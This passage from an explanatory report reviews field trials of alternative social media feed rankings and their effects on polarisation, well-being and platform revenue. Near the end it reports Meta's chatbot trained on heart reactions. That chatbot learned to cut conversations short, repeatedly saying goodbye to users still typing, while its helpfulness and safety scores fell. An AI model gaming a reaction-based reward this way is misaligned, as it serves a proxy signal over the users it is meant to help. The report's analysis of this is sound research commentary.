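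Three of the rankers won a competition judged by academics. The team chose the other two, Uprank Bridging and its variant, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw also helped pay for testing them.

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if they scored well for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same scores but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
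- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that upset expectations about Democrats and Republicans. News that Texas produces more solar energy than California would qualify.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
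- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 outlets that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, which also rates news sources, both considered reliable. It matched the stories to topics the user already saw and drew half of them from moderate outlets and a quarter from each side. They made up at most 15% of a user's daily posts.

The two Uprank rankers score a post only on its wording. Despite their names, they do not check whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. Diverse Approval is closer to bridging-based ranking as platforms have used it, but it relies on a model's predictions of approval instead of real votes.

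### Slightly less polarised, slightly less satisfied

Stray and colleagues surveyed people when they joined, again in the week before the election, and again in the week before the inauguration. The polarisation index combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. For the well-being measure, people reported how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

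A separate index covered experiences on each platform over the same two weeks. People reported whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

The table shows changes relative to the control group, measured in standard deviations. A negative number is an improvement for polarisation but a decline for experience and well-being. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

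| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The fall in polarisation is small. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people rated their own party about 40 degrees above the other, and the rankers narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the fall is equivalent to undoing about two and a half years of that rise. Roughly half of the fall in the index came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which is less clearly a benefit than feeling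 warmer towards the other.

The fall in polarisation is also less certain than it looks. The researchers registered ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the worse experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation would not. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier experiment on X had found a similar effect.

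As planned, the researchers pooled the results from the five rankers to test whether changes of this general kind reduce polarisation. But the pooled figure averages over very different feeds, and the trial was too small to show which ranker worked best. Adding the penalty for toxic posts appears to have nearly tripled the effect of Uprank Bridging, for example, but that difference could be due to chance.

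### What the expert-rated news did

Add News is the closest thing to a field trial of expert-informed ranking, because outside raters had chosen its sources. It produced the largest fall in polarisation and the largest decline in reported experience. Its original aim was to make people better informed, but the Add News group did no better than the control group at judging whether five recent headlines were true.

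The decline in experience would move an average user from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 47th. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news makes people feel bad, and that posts which contradict their assumptions are unpleasant to read. They also suggest that the rankers may have replaced political posts people valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts. This explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes but not Add News, which removed nothing, and experience hardly changed under Diverse Approval, which made the same kind of replacement.

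*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge newsletter post about the results, gives a more ordinary explanation. The rankers had not gone through a cycle of user testing, while commercial feeds have had years of it, so a first attempt by academics would probably feel a little worse even if its aims were better.

The experience index is also an awkward measure of welfare, because a distressing report could lower a ranker's score even if people were glad to have read it. The surveys did not ask people whether posts had been worth their time or whether they would have chosen to keep their new ranking.

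### Why well-being might not have moved

The pooled effect on well-being was almost exactly zero, with a likely range from a loss of 0.04 standard deviations to a gain of 0.03. This rules out a large benefit from these rankers as people used them. But a trial this precise has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.05 standard deviations. In the 2020 deactivation trial, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so the re-ranking trial could easily have missed a useful improvement.

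The rankers also affected only a small part of what people saw. The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Participants averaged roughly ten minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, although more than half had reported spending over an hour and a half a day on social media. A ranking used for ten minutes a day would have to be extremely good to affect how rested somebody felt in the morning.

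Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept it installed for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Early dropout should not bias the comparison, because everyone had at least two weeks of unaltered feeds before their ranker started. Later, the treated and control groups answered surveys at similar rates, and the researchers found no sign that the people who stayed in each group differed in the characteristics recorded.

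Stray and colleagues expect larger political effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also cover phones, users who became less polarised would share less polarising posts, and journalists and politicians would have reason to write differently. This is plausible, but the decline in users' experience might grow too, unless the company first fixed whatever they disliked. Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let users of Bluesky and related apps try such feeds.

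### More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit

Stray and colleagues report that their rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. These changes amount to about 7% of average use on Facebook and about 11% on both Reddit and X.

The figures represent the five rankers less well than they seem to. On every platform, they are within 0.001 minutes of the paper's separate estimate for the two Uprank rankers. A simple average of all five rankers gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X. The other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model may have given them almost no weight.

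Four of the five rankers followed the same broad pattern. The fifth, Diverse Approval, had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit and reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

The team says it does not know why the platforms differed. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the new rankings a relief and stayed longer, while Facebook and Reddit were not yet that bad. The guess is reasonable for most of the rankers, but it does not explain why Diverse Approval, which also aimed to calm political content, drove people away from X.

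As in the two-selves model, neither a rise nor a fall in minutes shows whether users gained.

### Less anger in the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues looked for effects as people read their feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X for ten days with a browser extension that did not change their feeds for the first three days.

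A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of what people saw. The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. One moved flagged posts far down the feed and reduced people's exposure to them by 91%. The other added extra flagged posts and raised exposure by 23%.

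People rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short questions that appeared among the posts. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness than their control group. Those who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

In a survey after the trial, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

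This is the best evidence that a change in ranking alone can make people feel better, but the result depends on when people were asked about their anger. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group was asked shortly after seeing a hostile post, while the treated group was asked at the point where such a post would have been. The difference between the groups therefore reflects the immediate effect of one post, and the difference in average mood over a whole session was probably smaller.

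At the end of the study, the groups also did not differ significantly in how often they recalled feeling angry or sad while reading social media over the past week. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were short-lived. They could still matter, because a permanent change to the ranking would spare people the same small irritation every day. A survey about the past week may not be sensitive enough to detect this benefit.

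Stray and colleagues tried to measure such momentary feelings over six months. They used surveys in the feed to ask people whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted, and found no effect. But they received only about 2,300 answers, too few to contradict the earlier result.

### A more enjoyable feed on Bluesky

A browser extension can only rearrange a feed that a company has already built, apart from any posts it adds. On Bluesky, a team led by William Brady could build whole feeds, and compared three of them over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in *Nature*. It randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of these feeds:

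- an engagement feed, which imitated the ranking on platforms such as X;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which lowered the rank of people who post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The last feed is based on the observation that a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Ranking by engagement can make these users look like a large part of the population, so limiting their reach should give readers a more accurate picture of other people, as well as a calmer feed.

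The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people considered toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share significantly differently from the other groups.

The diversified feed exposed people to less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed did and gave them a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

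This is the most encouraging welfare result from these trials, because people were judging the platform after weeks of using a different ranking. It also suggests that a cleaner feed need not be duller. But the university does not give the size of the difference, or report any difference before the election, when outrage was less common in the engagement feed. The diversified feed also changed three things at once, so the result does not show whether people enjoyed the absence of prolific posters, the lack of insults or the better conversation.

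Bluesky's users lean left, and many had just seen their side lose an election, so they may have been especially grateful for a break from angry politics in those weeks. The researchers also built their own imitation of an engagement feed, without a large company's years of tuning and detailed user histories. A company's version might have been more enjoyable or more infuriating.

### Turning the algorithm off

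A simpler test is to replace engagement ranking with a chronological feed, as academics working with Meta did on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. According to the summary of that work in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

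A companion trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), had a similar result. From late September to late December 2020, it reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics, but this did not reduce polarisation.

For a while, these trials were the main evidence that ranking has little political effect. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The chronological trial therefore compared the chronological feed partly with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, and its results may not apply to the ordinary one.

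In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a trial on X without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

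Switching to an algorithmic feed or to a chronological one didn't clearly affect well-being. People who switched to the algorithmic feed reported well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower than those who stayed on the chronological one, and those who switched the other way reported a change of 0.01. Both could easily be due to chance. Neither switch affected polarisation.

Turning the algorithm on moved people's political views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off did not move people's views back.

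Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative political activists, and some users followed those accounts, which would then still appear in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher among users who had switched to the algorithm than among those who never switched. The explanation is convincing, although people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial may also differ from other users in ways that affect how they react.

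The Twitter audit treated the chronological feed as the user's own choice, but an algorithm had probably helped some users choose whom to follow. Algorithms have probably also shaped the wishes that long-standing users report, which matters for anyone who wants to rank feeds by those wishes.

The null results on well-being also show that simply removing engagement ranking is not the alternative its critics have in mind. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, regardless of what the reader would find worthwhile. On X, chronological feeds did contain more news, with outlets writing 27% of the posts, compared with 11% in the algorithmic feeds. But chronological order did not prioritise useful posts, such as practical guides, over quarrels.

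### A campaign for sleep that kept people awake

A platform can try to help its users by adding videos to the feed instead of changing how it is ranked. For a week in the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran videos it had asked 28 celebrities to record, telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that the campaign made people stay up later.

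The platform randomly chose a tenth of its users for the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant, b, to their scores for the reminder videos:

score = usual ranking score + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video needs a score of 1.0 to enter someone's feed and a reminder scores 0.8. If b is 0.3, the reminder enters the feed and displaces another video. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one video per person. The app serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

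Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During that week, the campaign group as a whole spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Total use returned to normal after about six weeks, but night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

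The researchers think that the recommender learned from how users responded to the reminders. In their account, it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and didn't get the data it needed to correct the estimate. The reminders provided that data, because when people watched a singer tell them to go to bed, the system recorded an interest in singers. It kept using that information after the boost had ended.

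Several results support this. The campaign did not affect people who never opened the app at night, so it did not change the whole platform. The app showed people in the campaign group more videos in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content, such as games and anime, and fewer about books, cars and current affairs. These shifts lasted at least eight weeks. A video reminder that was only charming or novel should not have changed how often the app recommended games two months later.

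The share of celebrity entertainment in people's recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while games rose by nearly 4% in both periods. If the recommender had learned that people liked celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to gain most. Perhaps it learned instead from people who stayed up one night and watched what people usually watch at 3 a.m. Either way, it learned to recommend more of what had held people's attention.

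Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between users and content, and suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover hidden tastes. The platform had called the campaign a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Whether users gained depends on which description is right. Some may have been delighted to discover anime while others were exhausted at work, but the trial measured only time on the app and the content of feeds, not sleep, mood or regret.

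The experiment shows why good content is not enough when the system still learns from viewing. A recommender trained on people's answers the next morning might have learned the opposite from the same night. The problem could also affect trials that use browser extensions, because the platform's algorithm keeps learning from what people do with their altered feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran long enough to detect some of this effect, but a ten-day trial may miss it.

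### What nobody has tried

None of these trials ranked posts by users' own reflective preferences. Diverse Approval came closest because it used judgements of whether people would find a post valuable, but a language model made those judgements for the average Democrat and the average Republican. Add News and the Bluesky feed reflected what raters and researchers thought would be good for people, and the chronological feeds reflected whom people followed.

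The studies in earlier sections do not show whether people are better off when their feeds are ranked differently. Nobody used the feed that the Twitter audit built from users' answers, the trials of Bonsai and Compass were small, and Burton and colleagues measured beliefs rather than well-being. Kuaishou and Facebook have put predicted survey answers into live rankings but did not report effects on general well-being.

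To test ranking by endorsement directly, researchers would train a ranking on delayed ratings like those Forethought proposes, use it for the feeds on people's phones for several months, and then ask those people about regret and well-being as well as the posts themselves. Until someone does this, the disappointing results on well-being are evidence against the rankings that researchers have tried, but little evidence about ranking by endorsement.

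In the table, a dash marks trials whose reported results concern only politics, content or use.

| Trial | What it changed | Users' welfare | Politics, content and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues: 9,386 users, six months | Five new rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit | No change in well-being; slightly worse reported experience | Slightly less polarisation; less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |
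| Piccardi and colleagues: 1,256 users, ten days | Fewer or more hostile political posts on X | Anger and sadness fell or rose in the feed, with no difference afterwards | Feelings towards the other party became warmer or colder; no clear change in engagement |
| Northwestern University: 2,000 users, eight weeks | Engagement, chronological or "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky | More enjoyment with the diversified feed than the engagement feed after the election | Engagement feed raised outrage and political content by about 37%, later nearly 80% |
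| Gauthier and colleagues: 4,965 users, seven weeks | Algorithmic or chronological feed on X | No clear change in well-being | Turning the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions to the right; turning it off did not reverse this |
| Meta's chronological trial, 2020 | Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | – | Less use; no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes |
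| Nyhan and colleagues: 23,377 users, three months | Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | – | No reduction in polarisation |
| Luo and colleagues: 200,000 users, one week and eight weeks of follow-up | A boost for videos telling people to go to bed | – | Night use up 14.75% and total use up 2.18% during the campaign; lasting changes in recommendations |

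## Can a platform afford to rank for what users endorse?

A platform can probably afford to rank partly for what users endorse. Large companies report that they have demoted clickbait, sent fewer notifications and used survey answers in ranking without losing users in the long run. No company has shown that it could afford to give up the hours people spend on its platform and later regret.

### What time is worth

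An advertising platform's revenue is roughly:

revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% on a year earlier. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that daily users of its apps grew by only 3%, to 3.64 billion, so most of the growth came from earning more per person. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that Meta showed more ads and charged more for them. If revenue fell in proportion to time, a change that reduced the time users spent on its apps by 1% would cost Meta about $650 million a quarter. The loss could be smaller, since a platform can show more ads per hour.

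The time users spend on a platform responds to a new ranking within days, but the number of users changes slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform loses 4% of its users each month, and a new ranking cuts revenue per user by 5% but lowers the monthly loss to 3.5%. The platform earns 5% less in the first month. From the eleventh month, it earns more each month from the users it started with than it would have under the old ranking, because more of them are left. Its total earnings from them catch up after about 25 months, and over their whole time on the platform they bring in 8.6% more.

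Anyone judging this ranking by a two-week A/B test would reject it, and so would a manager with annual targets. But some changes are not worth making even in the long run. If the new ranking lowered the monthly loss only to 3.9%, the platform would never recover what it gave up by switching.

### A click counts once, however good the item

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, describe a case in which patience nearly removes the conflict. On each visit in their model, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Everybody values popular items equally on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users, p, and less than nothing to the rest:

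value of a niche item = (1 − p)/p for those who love the type, and −1 for everyone else

If p is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to the others, so it averages zero, the same as doing something else. A popular item is worth 1 in the main example. The model also adds a random amount to every option on every visit, so people sometimes pick things they usually dislike. The chance that a user picks either recommended item is then:

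P(pick) = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two items' average values to that user. A user shown two popular items picks one of them 84.5% of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the chance of a pick falls to 75.5% for an ordinary user and rises to almost 100% for someone who loves the niche. Engagement counts every pick equally, whether the item was worth 1 or 99, so a gain of 15 points for one user cannot make up for a loss of 9 points for each of the other 99. A platform that maximises engagement therefore shows only popular items.

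Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each type and dropping the niche item once the user's choices suggest that they don't love it. When p is tiny, a true enthusiast almost always picks the niche item, so the platform can drop it after one refusal. Ordinary users refuse it 91% of the time on the first visit and then see only popular items. The platform's loss from the experiment therefore comes mostly on the first visit, while enthusiasts benefit on every later visit. The table compares this rule with always showing popular items.

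| How far ahead the platform looks | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
| This visit only | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| About 10 visits | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| About 100 visits | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| About 1,000 visits | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Utility here means the value of whatever the user ends up doing. The 53% gain is an average: all of it goes to the few enthusiasts, and everyone else has a slightly worse first visit. The rule loses so little engagement because enthusiasts are easy to spot. With the same rule, someone who would only moderately enjoy opera might skip the first clip on a bad evening and never see another. In simulations with a wider spread of tastes, which the platform did not know in advance, Besbes and colleagues used a fixed trial period instead. A patient platform still lost very little engagement, and users still gained considerably.

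The model has only two types of item, and users never tire of either. Users also return no matter how good or bad their last visit was, so the model probably understates what a satisfied user is worth to the platform. The most important assumption for a social media feed is that users always choose what is best for them. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, some engagement is worth nothing to the user, and a platform that removes it may never get that time back. Besbes and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that a platform loses little by helping people discover things, but no reason to think the same about reducing compulsive use.

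### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook accepted that people would spend less time on the platform, in the hope of gaining something more valuable. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes internal memos that show fear within the company that users would eventually leave.

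In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was more connection with people and less solitary consumption of media. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told users he expected them to spend less time on Facebook but that the remaining time would be more valuable. In an earnings release quoted by Nieman Lab, he said the company's changes had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

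The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, based on internal notes, that Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used experiments to estimate which kinds of feedback led people to post more. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a comment of more than a few words earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were (0.3 for strangers). A stranger's comment could therefore earn 9 points regardless of its tone.

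People in the survey answered questions about feedback, not about the posts in their feeds. Facebook used their answers to help choose its weights but still ranked by engagement.

The change mostly benefited Facebook at first. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to a 2019 note that Metz describes, MSI brought more daily users, more revenue and more time in the News Feed during 2018. Both accounts of time spent could be right if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook. But by April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased visits.

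A benefit to users is harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Staff found that people considered posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen, and data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was giving angry voices more prominence.

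Publishers and politicians also adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative as a result. An ordinary A/B test misses most of this harm, because people in the control group also read the angrier posts.

Facebook's later decisions suggest how much engagement it was willing to give up to fix its ranking. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for health and civic posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare, a change that had limited false content in tests. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, and Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she recorded that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

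That autumn, Facebook planned to cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero. This had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog's summary of press reports. In 2021 the company began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, after users said in surveys that they wanted less politics.

### YouTube's "valued watch time"

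YouTube first changed its target from clicks to watch time. When it added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, YouTube wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). People had been clicking on one video after another to find the one they wanted. The company also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016.

YouTube later began to measure "valued watch time", which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. If somebody watches a three-star video for 20 minutes and a five-star one for 10, the valued watch time is 10 minutes. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't give any, and engineers check its predictions against ratings they kept out of its training.

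This improves on counting hours, but it still rewards length. A three-minute tutorial rated five stars contributes less than a rambling hour-long video on the same subject rated four. YouTube also kept counting hours. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender had been changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", but Fortune reported that the company had two new internal measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

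YouTube says that quality has been good for business. Demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, after the initial dip described earlier. In 2019 the company began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Americans then spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. But YouTube also says that few viewers find these videos satisfying and that many advertisers avoid them, so it had little revenue to lose by demoting them. Demoting popular videos that people regret watching would cost it much more.

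In February 2026, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow testified in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" (*YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, The Star, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents in which engagement was a priority. The testimony and the documents could both be accurate, since a company can include predicted satisfaction in its ranking score and still judge its teams by hours watched. YouTube says its system follows no set formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight a star rating gets relative to an hour of viewing.

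YouTube is still adding signals other than watching. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do (quoted in Search Engine Journal). MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) reports that YouTube's short-video ranking will favour original work, following similar moves by Meta and X.

Some YouTube viewers can also type a description of a feed they want. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they could keep three such feeds, or eight with a paid Premium membership. The feature is available only in English to signed-in viewers in the United States, and a prompt expires after 30 days without use. YouTube does not yet know how the feature affects creators' views and revenue, which it is still tracking.

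### Losses that recover and losses that don't

YouTube's tabloid test and Facebook's two-year test without some quality terms suggest that better quality can reduce use at first and increase it later. In Facebook's test, the terms with the largest effect on early activity were those demoting clickbait and pages built to carry ads. People click on this content and are then disappointed, so it makes sense that the loss from demoting it should be temporary.

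In tests, people used platforms less when engagement ranking was dropped altogether. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, the time they spent on it fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election trials, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The companies' usual rankings also included quality terms, so these losses come from removing the whole ranking system, not just predicted clicks.

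Notifications are another way to bring people back, and Meta (2022) reported in an engineering post that Instagram sent substantially fewer of them with no initial decline in engagement. Instagram used a model that estimates how much difference each notification makes, instead of how likely the user is to click on it. For example, a woman who opens Instagram every morning at eight will click on a notification sent at that time nearly every day, but she would have opened the app anyway.

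A later system penalises repetitive notifications, such as several about the same person. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that the system significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the share that users clicked on. The second result is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because cutting the notifications people were least likely to click would raise that share even if total clicks fell. Still, these changes probably spared people some annoyance at very little cost. They also show that a platform is most likely to find cheap reforms where it interrupts people without gaining anything from it.

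### Does a subscription remove the conflict?

A subscriber pays the same fee however much they watch, so an extra hour of viewing earns the company nothing directly. The company needs people to renew, which is closer to a considered decision than letting the next episode play, although many people renew because they forget to cancel.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, all of whom worked at Netflix during the project, report an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. By the measures below, the improved system increased viewing:

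| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |

Netflix's improved system recommended the most popular 5% of titles less and moderately popular ones more. Engagement rose, and the shift was roughly in the direction Besbes and colleagues recommend. But Netflix achieved it by predicting tastes better from viewing data, not by trying out unusual titles on people, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

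Viewers found more titles they liked, but the share of titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share with a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the system led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these tended to suit them less well. The experiment did not measure whether people were glad to have spent the extra time.

Netflix still trains its recommender on engagement, such as plays and thumbs ratings, as a stand-in for long-term retention. People cancel rarely and for many reasons but press play every day, so the company has far more data on plays. More viewing is also valuable to the company. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to its recommender from ten years ago would cut the number of days on which users play something by 4%, and compare the damage to an earlier loss valued at more than $1 billion.

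A subscription therefore reduces the conflict without removing it. A subscriber who watches one beloved series a year and keeps paying is an excellent customer for Netflix, but would earn an advertising platform almost nothing. Yet Netflix cannot easily tell that person from somebody who is about to cancel, and a subscriber who watches compulsively every night seems the least likely to cancel. A company selling the sort of feed that Forethought proposes would have the same problem unless it asked its customers what they valued.

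### A chatbot trained on hearts

AI assistants write answers instead of choosing them from a pool, but their developers also have to decide what to optimize for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users can add to its messages. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

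The researchers trained one model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward when training the chatbot. Two other rewards covered helpfulness and safety, and came from models trained on the judgements of expert annotators. The three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
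| Heart reactions in an A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the most heavily trained version, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training on hearts had taught the chatbot to end conversations.

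Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method can raise hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their own results contradict this. They do prefer the version with the smaller weight. The 28% rise is only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, whereas the 16% fall in the helpfulness score is an average over the chatbot's answers. That score comes from a model, however, so the fall does not mean that people got 16% less help.

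A heart seems closer to endorsement than a click does, but this chatbot still went wrong, by cutting conversations short rather than dragging them out. Moving away from time spent is therefore not enough to make a target safe. The researchers suggest that future training should count hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A feed could similarly require items to meet a minimum quality score before ranking them by users' reactions.

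### What looks cheap and what looks costly

Removing things that people neither want nor come back for, such as redundant notifications and clickbait, reduces use the least. Adding predicted survey answers to an engagement ranking also seems unlikely to reduce use much, since use rose slightly when Kuaishou and Meta did it. Offering new users a wider variety of items probably reduces use little too, although the argument for this is mainly theoretical.

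Platforms lose money when they rank without engagement predictions, and also when they remove material that holds people's attention against their better judgement. Hiding toxic posts reduced time spent on Facebook, though the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's rankers had mixed effects on use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If a ranking removed only a tenth of that use, and revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $2 billion a quarter.

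Harming users can also cost a platform money. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 American states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Veiga reports that the company recorded a $9.89 billion charge for it in the third quarter, slightly more than its profit that quarter. At $2 billion a quarter, losses from the hypothetical ranking would take a little over a year to equal that charge.

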